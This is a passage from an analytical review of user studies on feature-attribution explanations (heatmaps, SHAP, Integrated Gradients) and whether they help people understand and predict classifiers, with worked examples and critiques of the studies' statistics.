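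The published test statistics make it possible to estimate how large that correlation would be. Being in the EluciDebug group has a correlation of about 0.56 with a participant's rank on the mental-model test and about 0.59 with the rank of the participant's classifier, using the F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.77. With no relationship within the groups, the overall correlation would be

$$0.56\times0.59\approx0.33$$

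The reported 0.28 is slightly lower, so it is no evidence that, among people with the same tools, those who understood the classifier better also improved it more.

Participants received explanations and editing tools together, so either could have produced the better classifiers. People may already know which words relate to hockey and benefit from a way to enter them, whether or not they understand the program. Separating the two effects would require a study that includes people who can edit without seeing explanations and people who see explanations but cannot edit.

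### Explanations without a way to respond

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used this design with the same kind of hockey and baseball messages. Participants reviewed 20 predictions by a naive Bayes classifier. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted, but not which sport each word favoured. Within each half, one third gave no feedback, one third confirmed or corrected the label, and one third named three words the classifier should use and the sport they belonged to. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 180 people each time, first using a classifier with 76.5% accuracy and then one with 94.4%.

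With the weaker classifier, explanations made participants more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback had the worst experience. Explanations increased frustration by a similar amount whether or not people could give feedback, although the researchers had expected the frustration to come mainly from seeing errors without being able to fix them. Participants commented mostly on the classifier's poor quality. With the stronger classifier, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration, but asking people for words without showing them an explanation reduced their trust compared with doing neither.

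The researchers applied each participant's feedback to the classifier afterward. In the first experiment, suggested words raised its accuracy by 9.7 percentage points and corrected labels raised it by 7.1. Seeing explanations changed these gains by less than 0.2 points, which suggests that people can supply useful words without knowing which ones the program already uses. The EluciDebug study did not compare feedback given with and without explanations.

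Explanations had little chance to help in this task, though. Participants could choose good words just by reading the message, and the classifier didn't change while they worked, so they never saw the effect of a suggestion. An EluciDebug user who wants to know why a message is still in the wrong folder depends much more on the explanation. The highlighting also seems to have influenced people's choices. With the weaker classifier, 28% of the words suggested by people who saw highlights were among the classifier's top three, compared with 21% for people who didn't. With the stronger one, the figures were 52% and 40%.

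Many participants also misunderstood how the program learned. Of the 60 people in the first experiment who gave no feedback, 53% expected the classifier to get a message right that it had just got wrong. One thought it would "learn from" its mistakes, although nobody had told it which predictions were wrong. The proportion was 63% without explanations and 43% with them, but with only 30 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. A list of the words that influenced a prediction doesn't show when the program's rules will change.

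Correcting a system can also change what people think of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, ran one experiment with images and two with text. Participants who adjusted boxes around objects in images trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Believing that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference. In the text experiments, which resemble EluciDebug more closely, participants adjusted a list of words relevant to the topic, and this affected neither trust nor perceived accuracy. Participants in all conditions thought the image system got worse over time and the text system got better, though the accuracy of both stayed constant.

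Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. Moving a box corrects an error, because the box is either around the object or not, while choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. But the experiments also differed in whether they used images or text, and Smith-Renner and colleagues' results don't fit the explanation well. In their first experiment, people who suggested words thought the classifier was *less* accurate than people who gave no feedback did, even though choosing words was just as subjective there.

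### Judging faulty image classifiers

People have to realize that something is wrong with a program before they can correct it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% of the participants had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated whether each classifier was ready for customers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

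One dog-breed classifier was normal. Three had faults that produced wrong breed names: one had random values in its last layer, one had learned from random labels, and one received images of breeds that were not in its training data. Participants rejected all three, mainly because of the wrong names. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied on predictions instead of attributions, but this was sensible, because calling a beagle a pug is clearer evidence of a fault than an odd heatmap.

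The fifth classifier is a better test of the heatmaps. In its training photographs, every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, so the classifier could recognize the background instead of the dog. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, which meant that the shortcut still led to the right names. Participants saw heatmaps from three methods. Gradient maps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up the sensitivities along a path from a blank image to the real one. The average ratings were:

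| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

People rated the faulty classifier well below the normal one when they saw gradient maps or SmoothGrad, but slightly above it when they saw Integrated Gradients. The abstract's conclusion that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions" is too strong for the first two methods. However, the study had no group without heatmaps, and the strange backgrounds alone may have made some participants suspicious.

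For each method, most participants said the heatmap for this classifier did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some of them still recommended the classifier. To treat the unexpected heatmap as a reason to reject it, they would have needed to infer that a classifier that relies on snow will fail on a dog photographed indoors, and the correct names on the screen did not suggest this.

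Some faults would be hard to find however carefully people looked. In a separate computer test, Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. The heatmaps for those images looked much like those from a classifier trained with the right labels. Bacha and George (2025) report in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that conventional attributions also fail to expose some classifiers' reliance on small patches in images. Their alternative traces a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, but they did not test it with users.

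People do better when they know what the explanation ought to look like. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 713 people reviewed boxes that supposedly marked the part of a blurred photograph a face detector had used. The instructions said that the box should enclose the face, and participants had six seconds to confirm or move it. Their corrections were generally good, and whether the detector made most of its errors early or late had only small and inconsistent effects on their quality. But the detector was fictitious, so these results show that people can find a face and move a box onto it, not that they understood a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had the harder task of deciding what a misplaced highlight implied about future predictions.

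Letting people test their suspicions can help with that task. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a small study in which participants looked for faults in an agent that had learned its behaviour by trial and error. Some watched a video of selected highlights, while others could request clips of particular behaviour. The second group was more successful, and six of its eight members revised their first theory of the fault after seeing the clips they requested. The clips were not feature attributions, but EluciDebug users could test their suspicions in a similar way by changing a word's weight and watching which messages moved.

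## Whether a correct attribution gives the user a correct understanding

EluciDebug could read exact scores off its own arithmetic. For most other learned systems, researchers have to work hard to make the scores correct. They seldom spell out why correct scores should improve anyone's mental model. The argument needs four premises:

1. The scores match what drove the prediction.
2. Knowing what drove some predictions is enough to work out how the system treats other inputs.
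3. Users read the scores correctly.
4. Users turn what they have read into accurate predictions.

Baer and colleagues point out that most evaluations measure an attribution's correctness computationally and assume that correct attributions lead to human understanding. The computational measurements are also less straightforward than they seem.

### Scoring correctness without users

Researchers can't look up the true attribution for a neural network, so they measure correctness indirectly. In one family of measures, they remove features in order of their scores and record how far the prediction falls. In the "power play" example, an attribution that ranks "play" first does better, because deleting "play" lowers the probability of hockey by 0.40 and deleting "power" lowers it by 0.30. But the measure uses only the ranking, so scores of 0.15 for "power" and 0.25 for "play" would do as well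 as scores of 0.01 and 0.39.

Removal is harder to define for images. A photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything the classifier has learned from, so its score may fall just because the picture is strange. Some researchers retrain the classifier after each removal to avoid this, but they are then testing a different classifier from the one they set out to explain. The result also depends on the filler used to replace the removed pixels. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a measure favours attribution methods that internally use the same filler as the measure.

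A second family of measures compares the highlighted area with a known location, usually a box drawn around the object. In the "pointing game", a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box. Intersection over union divides the area the highlight and the box share by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or 33%.

Measures that score a heatmap by how well it matches a box drawn around the object assume that the classifier uses the object. In an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, a classifier instead recognized Great Pyrenees by the snow behind them. A correct heatmap for that classifier would highlight the snow and score poorly, while an incorrect one that highlighted the dog would score well.

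### Heatmaps that follow whatever stands out

In a well-known earlier case, the heatmaps of a classifier that separated horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so researchers concluded that the heatmaps had exposed a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the heatmaps would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

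They trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each class had it, so it gave no clue to the class. In the third, no photograph had it. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Given a random dog and a random cat, they ranked the dog as more dog-like 92% of the time when the watermark was distributed as in training, but only 79% when it was equally common in both classes.

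Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps with five common methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, for test photographs with and without the watermark. For all three kinds of network, the watermark's area received about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Among networks trained on watermarked photographs, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph accounted for 61% to 70% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been useful in training accounted for 2% to 3%. The heatmaps gave the watermark more importance for networks trained without watermarks than for networks that relied on it.

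This doesn't prove that the heatmaps were incorrect in the sense of premise 1. The networks trained without watermarks ranked 90% of pairs correctly on clean photographs but 85% when most of the dogs and a few of the cats had a watermark, so an unfamiliar watermark can affect a prediction. A network trained on useless watermarks may also need to subtract them to detect the fur underneath. In both cases the watermark contributes to the output without being a clue to the class. Clark and colleagues tested whether heatmaps pick out clues, which is what a user looking for shortcuts wants to know. Removal measures can't determine this, because a heatmap scores well on them for highlighting any feature that affects the output.

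The heatmaps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter that does not use the network. When Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high numbers, the pictures looked the same and the retrained networks were about as accurate. But gradient-based SHAP and one other method now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The cause may be the baseline, since an image of all zeros is black under one code and white under the other.

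A theorem by Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, suggests why such different methods behave alike. They consider methods that have the summation property, give zero to features the system never uses, and explain a sum of two systems by adding their scores. For a smooth system $f$ and a baseline $x'$, every such method gives feature $j$ the score

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,(x_j-x'_j)+\text{remainder}$$

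where the derivative measures how sensitive the output is to the feature. If the baseline is black, the main term is zero for every black pixel, whatever the network has learned, and tends to be larger for bright ones. The remainder vanishes for a linear system. For others, Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound it, under a further continuity condition, by a quantity that grows with the system's curvature and the number of inputs. A colour image of the size used in the watermark study has 49,152 inputs, so the bound leaves plenty of room for methods to differ.

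The watermark study used one type of network and each method's default settings. It also discarded the signs of the scores, which might have shown the watermark pushing predictions towards "dog" in the networks that relied on it. Still, a viewer cannot conclude from a highlighted watermark that the classifier has learned a shortcut. Comparing the predictions with and without the watermark would be a better test.

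### Equal bars, different rules

Suppose the attribution scores are exactly right. A system takes two yes/no features, each independently and equally likely to be yes or no, and both are "yes" for the current input. If the system follows an AND rule, it outputs 1 when both features are "yes" and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 1/4. Learning that one feature is "yes" raises the expected output to 1/2, and learning that the other is too raises it to 1. The first feature learned therefore adds 1/4 and the second adds 1/2, and averaging over both orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 3/8.

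Under an OR rule, one "yes" is enough. The first "yes" raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature has a Shapley value of 1/8. The values in the SHAP documentation match those calculated here for both rules.

A chart that scales its bars to the largest score would look identical for the AND rule and the OR rule. But if one feature changes to "no", the AND output drops to 0 while the OR output stays at 1.

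Printing the starting value and the size of each score would separate these two rules, since 1/4 plus two scores of 3/8 is not the same chart as 3/4 plus two scores of 1/8. It doesn't work in general. Compare a "match" rule, which outputs 1 when the features agree and 0 when they differ, with a system that outputs the share of features that are "yes":

| Rule | Starting value | Score of each feature | Output if one feature changes | Output if both change |
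|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Match | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of "yes" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two charts are the same in every number, and the systems disagree about every change.

Two terms from *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describe what is missing. A feature is necessary if changing it alone changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the output however the other features change. Each "yes" is necessary but not sufficient under the AND rule, and sufficient but not necessary under the OR rule. According to *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), a Shapley value is an average of how much the feature adds to the sufficiency of other sets of features. The user cannot tell from this average what a particular change will do. The paper quotes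 a remark that developers therefore "rely on their own mental model of what the values represent", which means they already need a mental model to interpret an explanation that was supposed to supply one.

The averaging can also produce scores that look wrong. Under the OR rule, if the first feature is "yes" and the second is "no", the first alone guarantees an output of 1. The second still scores −1/8, because learning that it is "no" lowers the expected output when the first is unknown. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from three up, there is a yes/no rule under which a feature irrelevant to the prediction gets a non-zero score. For any odd number from three up, there is also a rule under which a relevant feature gets zero. I think this refutes one use of Shapley values. The −1/8 is correct as an average, but it would mislead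 a user who wants to know whether the second feature matters for this input.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result, which covers every attribution method that has both the summation property and a property they call linearity. Linearity requires that if a system is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

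A system might estimate an applicant's chance of repaying a loan from income alone. If it gives 0.6 to an applicant who earns $40,000, and its average output over the baseline is 0.4, the summation property requires income to score +0.2, because income is the only feature. That score depends only on the output at $40,000 and the average. Two systems can therefore both give income +0.2 even if the output rises with income around $40,000 in one and falls in the other, as long as their outputs at much higher and lower incomes keep the average at 0.4. The applicant can't tell from the score whether a raise would help.

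The proof applies this construction to one feature among many. It shows that for any behaviour near an input and any attribution score, some system has both. The result requires two things. First, the baseline must put some weight on values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as it does if it includes even one sufficiently different training example. Second, the family of possible systems must be rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear systems don't because their slope is the same everywhere.

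Now suppose a user judges from the score alone whether the output would rise or fall. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all systems whose output rises, and the specificity the lowest over all those whose output falls. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves one half for each, and no way of reading the score can guarantee more. The same limit applies to using the score to judge whether the output responds to a feature at all. A Shapley value near zero doesn't establish that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a cancer trial's result, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study whose researchers interpreted it that way.

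The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that users of real systems are wrong half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied more typical cases. They prove that for a simple family of curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution, the sign of the score at $x=1$ disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time under certain baselines. They also trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

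I think this experiment is a little unfair to SHAP. The test treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, without checking whether the feature was above or below its average. That reading is wrong even for the mail filter, where SHAP is exactly right. The absence of "inning" counts towards hockey, but adding the word pushes the message towards baseball. A user who knew that the word's count was below average would get the direction right. The image test also used single pixels, although people look at regions.

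The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and checking the output. They calculate that about 20,000 trials would be enough to detect whether a system responds to any of ten pixels in a watermark. The figure assumes a limit on how sharply the output can vary, an effect of at least 1% and a change in the pixels of up to 5%. The test would give no false alarms and detect over 90% of real effects. A user who wants to know what the mail filter would do without "inning" can delete the word and run the filter again.

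The theorem covers a single score for a single input, but users generally see many explanations along with the system's outputs. From one message in which the features differ, they could tell whether the system uses an AND rule or an OR rule. It takes experiments to find out whether people learn this way.

### Two hundred people and a faulty heatmap

Baer and colleagues set the correctness of a heatmap to four exact levels and measured how well people could then predict a classifier's output. Each of the 200 participants saw only one level. The inputs were the abstract curves described earlier. Each was a 200-point random walk with a peak or valley added over a 30-point stretch, and that peak or valley determined the curve's class. The random walk also had peaks and valleys just as large, so without the heatmap it was hard to tell which one determined the class.

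The correct heatmap covered the 30 points. For the other groups, the researchers slid it sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of those points and highlighted an irrelevant part of the curve as well. All the heatmaps had the same blur and noise, so participants could not spot an inaccurate one by its appearance. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the right answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback, with the heatmap still on the screen. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

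| Overlap with the true location | People | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0 | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5 | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4 | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Heatmap correctness clearly affected accuracy, which was about 15 points lower with the 70% correct heatmaps and 17 points lower with the 55% correct ones than with perfect ones. The effect of reducing correctness from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a 14.8-point loss in accuracy to a 1.7-point gain. Accuracy hardly differed between the 70% and 55% heatmaps.

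Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold beyond which more errors do no further harm. A simpler explanation is the floor at 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. People with the 70% heatmap were already within five points of that floor, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The spread of their scores was also close to the 11 points that guessing on 20 questions would produce. Above the floor, the two 15-percentage-point drops in correctness lowered accuracy by 6.6 and 8.1 points, which looks more like a steady decline.

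The results with perfect heatmaps are more surprising. Participants in that group averaged 69%, but few scored close to that, since 23 of the 51 scored at least 80% and many others stayed near chance. When asked for the pattern, only 14 of the 51 named peaks and valleys. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 did so, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Some high scorers may have learned to respond to the highlighted shape without being able to describe it, since an abstract curve is difficult to put into words.

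In their descriptions, 23 people across the four groups mentioned only the heatmap and not the curve. One wrote that the AI "focused on the hot areas". These participants had noticed where the highlight was but had not connected it to anything in the data. Many people with poor heatmaps also believed they understood the system. Among those with the 55% heatmap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with the perfect one.

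The heatmap showed feature importance rather than signed attribution. It highlighted the stretch of the curve that mattered, but didn't show whether that stretch was a peak or a valley, or which class it favoured. Baer and colleagues had to leave this out because a colour for each class would have given away the answer. Participants therefore had to discover the rule by comparing highlighted stretches across curves. The study tests whether people who know which part mattered can work out how the system uses it, but it can't show how many would have managed with signed scores.

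The study also didn't use a real classifier. The researchers assigned the labels by the rule that generated the curves, so the "AI" was always right and used one short stretch of each curve. This let them set exact levels of correctness, but a trained network might rely on several stretches at once or make mistakes. An attribution method might also err in ways other than shifting to one side. Because every group had a heatmap, it is unclear whether the worst heatmaps were useless or drew people away from the right place.

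I wish the study had included a group that knew the rule in advance. With 70% overlap, the highlight still covered most of the peak or valley, and someone who knew the rule could have found the rest by looking to one side. If that group had scored well, it would mean the faulty heatmaps mainly made the rule harder to learn rather than harder to apply.

### Where to look and what to look for

Colin and colleagues ran a larger experiment with real networks and real attribution methods. Their 1,150 participants learned to predict an image classifier's output on one of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, and most participants also saw heatmaps. All participants then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps. They could look back at the training examples during the test, so they relied less on memory.

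One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by overall shape. A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. On the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the images, so recognizing the animal was no help. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three rounds, for some of the conditions:

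| Heatmap during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM, which marks coarse regions using one of the network's last layers, raised accuracy by 21 points for huskies and wolves. Gradient maps were among the best methods for leaves but made no significant difference for huskies. None of the six methods tested helped with foxes. Unrelated heatmaps brought no clear benefit on any task, so showing users a picture was not enough by itself.

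Colin and colleagues then compared these results with a removal measure of correctness. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the methods that scored best for correctness were among the least useful to people. I wouldn't put much weight on the relationship being negative, because there were six methods and only two tasks on which any of them helped. The methods also differ in how cluttered their heatmaps look, which may matter more to a viewer than a small difference in correctness.

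Their explanation is that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the snow behind a husky, the viewer can see that it is snow. But both kinds of fox have ears, so if it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer can't tell whether the classifier is responding to the ear's length, its width or the colour of its fur. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The foxes had the most similar regions, but the three tasks differed in many ways, so comparing them can't show that similarity was the cause. The explanation also fits the experiment with curves, where most people couldn't name a peak or a valley even with a perfect highlight.

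Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, found similarly weak links between people's accuracy and measures of how well a heatmap locates the object. They showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the prediction. For general photographs, people's accuracy correlated at most 0.22 with how well the Grad-CAM heatmaps matched a box around the object. For Extremal Perturbation on general photographs, and for both methods on dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

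This is only indirect evidence about mental models, since a person can reject the label "lorikeet" by knowing what a lorikeet looks like. The correlations also cover only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, so "accuracy" there means willingness to accept the label. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues also tested a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and uses no information about the classifier. On the general photographs, including some altered to fool the classifier, people did about equally well with either heatmap or none, averaging 72.1% with this heatmap, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no heatmap.

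People in that study often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, because they could see the object for themselves. They could not check the label this way from the curves that Baer and colleagues used, which is probably one reason why errors in the heatmap did much more harm there. Another probable reason is that Baer and colleagues moved the highlight by up to 45% of its length, whereas the attribution methods in the image studies may have differed too little in correctness for people to benefit from the better ones.

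## How people reason from attributions, and where they misread them

Even exact scores help only if people read them correctly and use them to make predictions. Accuracy figures don't show how people reasoned when they failed. Someone who correctly predicts 60% of a system's outputs may be remembering similar cases, adding up the bars in the explanation or ignoring the explanation altogether. For *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues listened to people reasoning aloud and wrote a small program to imitate each way of reasoning. They then used the programs to infer how a larger group had reached its answers.

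### What people do with the bars

In the interviews, twenty undergraduates tried to predict which of two labels a classifier would give to cases with five measurements each, such as a wine's alcohol content, pH and sulphates. Everyone completed two sessions of ten cases, each with one of three displays: no explanation, unsigned importance bars or signed attribution bars. In the sessions with bars, participants predicted each output first without the bars and then with them. They saw the right answer after every case.

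People who had no explanation picked a few measurements that seemed to matter in general and ignored the rest. One participant dismissed pH after seeing a single wine that did not fit. Everyone who saw signed bars added up the influences on each side. They mostly looked at the longest bars and considered the short ones only when the two sides nearly balanced. One participant compared the number of blue bars with the number of red ones.

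Participants who saw unsigned bars used three strategies. Some looked at the measurements with the longest bars and tried to recall earlier wines with similar values. Others gave each measurement a direction from memory, such as "low sulphates means Type 1", and added up the bars as if they had signs. A few looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the measured values. One of them chose Type 1 whenever vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol. This rule is unreliable because alcohol can have a long bar when it is either very high or very low, and the two cases point to opposite labels.

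Signed bars show the direction of each measurement's effect, so people only have to add them up. With unsigned bars, people have to infer the direction from whole cases they remember or from their beliefs about each measurement, or try to do without it. Some gave up on the bars, including one participant who relied on them at first but went back to picking a few measurements because predictions based on the bars were sometimes wrong.

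The people who added up unsigned bars seem to have missed a shortcut. These bars left out all evidence against the classifier's prediction, so every visible bar supported the same label. Anyone who knew this, and knew that high alcohol favours Type 2, could have answered "Type 2" as soon as they saw an alcohol bar for a high-alcohol wine. Instead, one participant decided that the other bars together outweighed the bar for high sulphates, even though all of them had to support the same label. The tutorial for the later experiment would not have corrected this mistake, because it described the bars only as levels of importance.

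### A model of remembered cases

The programs build on instance-based learning, a theory in which people make decisions by recalling similar cases. In CoAX, the strength with which a new case $x$ brings back an old case $x'$ is

$$S(x,x')=e^{-\alpha d(x,x')+A},\qquad A=-\lambda\ln\Delta t$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two cases' measurements, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the strength falls as the distance grows. The activation $A$ declines with the time $\Delta t$ since the person saw the old case. The researchers set the decay rate $\lambda$ to 0.5, following earlier work, so a case from four times as long ago counts half as much. If $A$ is below a retrieval threshold $\rho$, the person cannot recall the case at all. The probability of answering with label $y$ is that label's share of the total strength of the cases the person can recall:

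$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{x':\,y'=y}S(x,x')}{\sum_{x'}S(x,x')}$$

Suppose a participant pays attention only to alcohol and sulphates, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and has to label a wine with values of 0.8 and 0.7. Let the distance be the average squared difference, with $\alpha=25$ and $\rho=-2.5$, which are close to the averages that the researchers later estimated. The participant has seen three relevant wines:

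| Wine | Alcohol, sulphates | Label | Time since seen | Distance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.6 | Type 2 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.6, 0.5 | Type 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.8, 0.7 | Type 2 | 400 | 0 | Forgotten |

Wine C is identical to the new one, but its activation of −3.0 is below the threshold. The probability of answering "Type 2" is therefore 0.26/(0.26 + 0.37), or 41%. The participant will probably say "Type 1", although the two closest matches were both Type 2. If wines A and B had been equally recent, the probability of answering "Type 2" would have been 68%.

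Three of the strategies use this memory in different ways. To imitate people who pick a few measurements, the program ranks the measurements by how well they have separated the two labels so far and compares cases only on the top few. To imitate people who follow the longest bars, it compares cases only on the measurements that have them. To imitate people who look for patterns in the bars, it stores the bars instead of the measurements.

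The adding strategy works differently. Each measurement $r$ has a bar of length $a_r^+$ and a direction $y_r$, which is +1 or −1, and the probability of one of the labels is

$$P(y=1)=\sigma\Bigl(\zeta\sum_r a_r^+\,y_r\Bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, and $\zeta$ measures how decisively the person responds to the total. Suppose the unsigned bars are 0.6 for alcohol, 0.3 for sulphates and 0.2 for vinegar taint, and the participant believes that only alcohol favours Type 2. The total is then 0.1, and with $\zeta=2.8$, the average estimate, the participant answers "Type 2" 57% of the time. A participant who thinks sulphates also favour Type 2 gets a total of 0.7 and answers "Type 2" 88% of the time. When the bars are signed, participants can read the directions from the screen instead of remembering them.

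### Accuracy with and without the bars

The main experiment had 335 online participants. The researchers had excluded another 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display, so the results apply to people who understood the basics. Each participant worked with one type of explanation and one dataset (incomes, forest types or wines). In each of two sessions, they had ten training cases with feedback and then 36 test cases. People who had trained with explanations saw them for half of the test cases.

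The table shows the percentage of outputs that participants predicted correctly, with the figure for simulated participants in brackets.

| Explanation in training | Visible in test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attribution | Yes | 85.8 (78.9) | 94.7 (96.4) | 83.8 (80.9) |
| Signed attribution | No | 79.7 (73.4) | 56.6 (56.2) | 66.7 (68.2) |
| Unsigned importance | Yes | 80.1 (77.4) | 61.7 (64.6) | 65.4 (65.8) |
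| Unsigned importance | No | 73.7 (69.3) | 58.6 (57.5) | 69.1 (68.8) |
| None | No | 68.4 (60.5) | 58.0 (55.8) | 61.3 (64.8) |

People did best with signed bars on the screen, although on the income data their lead over people with unsigned bars was not statistically significant. The forest results are a clear case of leakage. Accuracy was 94.7% with the signed bars but 56.6% without them, which is about the same as for people who never saw an explanation. These participants had learned to add up the bars, but they had learned almost nothing that helped them predict the classifier once the bars were removed.

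Bin Rawshan and colleagues report as a general trend that people who had trained with either type of explanation significantly outperformed the group without explanations, even after the bars were removed. Their detailed comparisons support this only for unsigned bars on the wine data. But the group without explanations was a quarter the size of the importance group and would have had only about 16 people per dataset, so the lack of other significant differences is not strong evidence against lasting learning. Even the 11-point advantage of signed attribution on the income data was not significant.

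### How well the model fits

The researchers fitted the strategies to each participant's answers in sets of 18 and kept the strategy that best explained each set. When signed bars were visible, participants matched only the adding strategy or guessing. Without the bars, 32% to 65% of participants, depending on the dataset, still matched the adding strategy, and the rest had gone back to picking a few measurements.

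When participants saw unsigned bars, 37–39% matched the adding strategy, 18–37% recalled cases with similar values on the longest bars, and 3–7% looked for patterns in the bars. Another 22–35% appeared to ignore the bars. People who added generally predicted the classifier best, but they had chosen the strategy themselves and may have been more careful. The researchers excluded from these comparisons about 14% of all participants, whose answers were indistinguishable from random guessing.

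The researchers compared CoAX with three standard learning programs that trained on the same ten cases as the participants. They measured fit by the average negative log-likelihood of a participant's answers. Lower values are better, and a coin toss would score 0.69.

| Display | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
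| Unsigned importance | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Signed attribution | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

For unsigned importance, CoAX gave a participant's actual answer a typical probability of 68%, compared with 55% for the best of the other programs. But CoAX could choose from several strategies for each person and had more adjustable parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes parameters:

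$$\text{BIC}=k\ln n+2n\times\text{NLL}$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of answers and NLL the measure in the table. By this criterion, CoAX's lead over the best alternative shrinks to 26.0 against 26.7 for no explanation and 25.8 against 27.0 for unsigned importance. For signed attribution, the paper marks CoAX's 25.7 as the best result, although the neural network has 21.3 and nearest neighbours 22.3.

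CoAX's BIC of 25.7 may be a mistake. The published values for the other programs match the BIC formula exactly with two parameters and 18 answers. With the three parameters that the paper lists for the adding strategy, the same formula would give CoAX a BIC of about 20, better than any alternative. The conclusion about signed attribution therefore depends on which figure is right.

Eighteen yes-or-no answers also give little evidence for telling strategies apart, since different strategies often lead to the same answer. A good check would be to simulate people with known strategies and count how often the fitting procedure identifies those strategies correctly.

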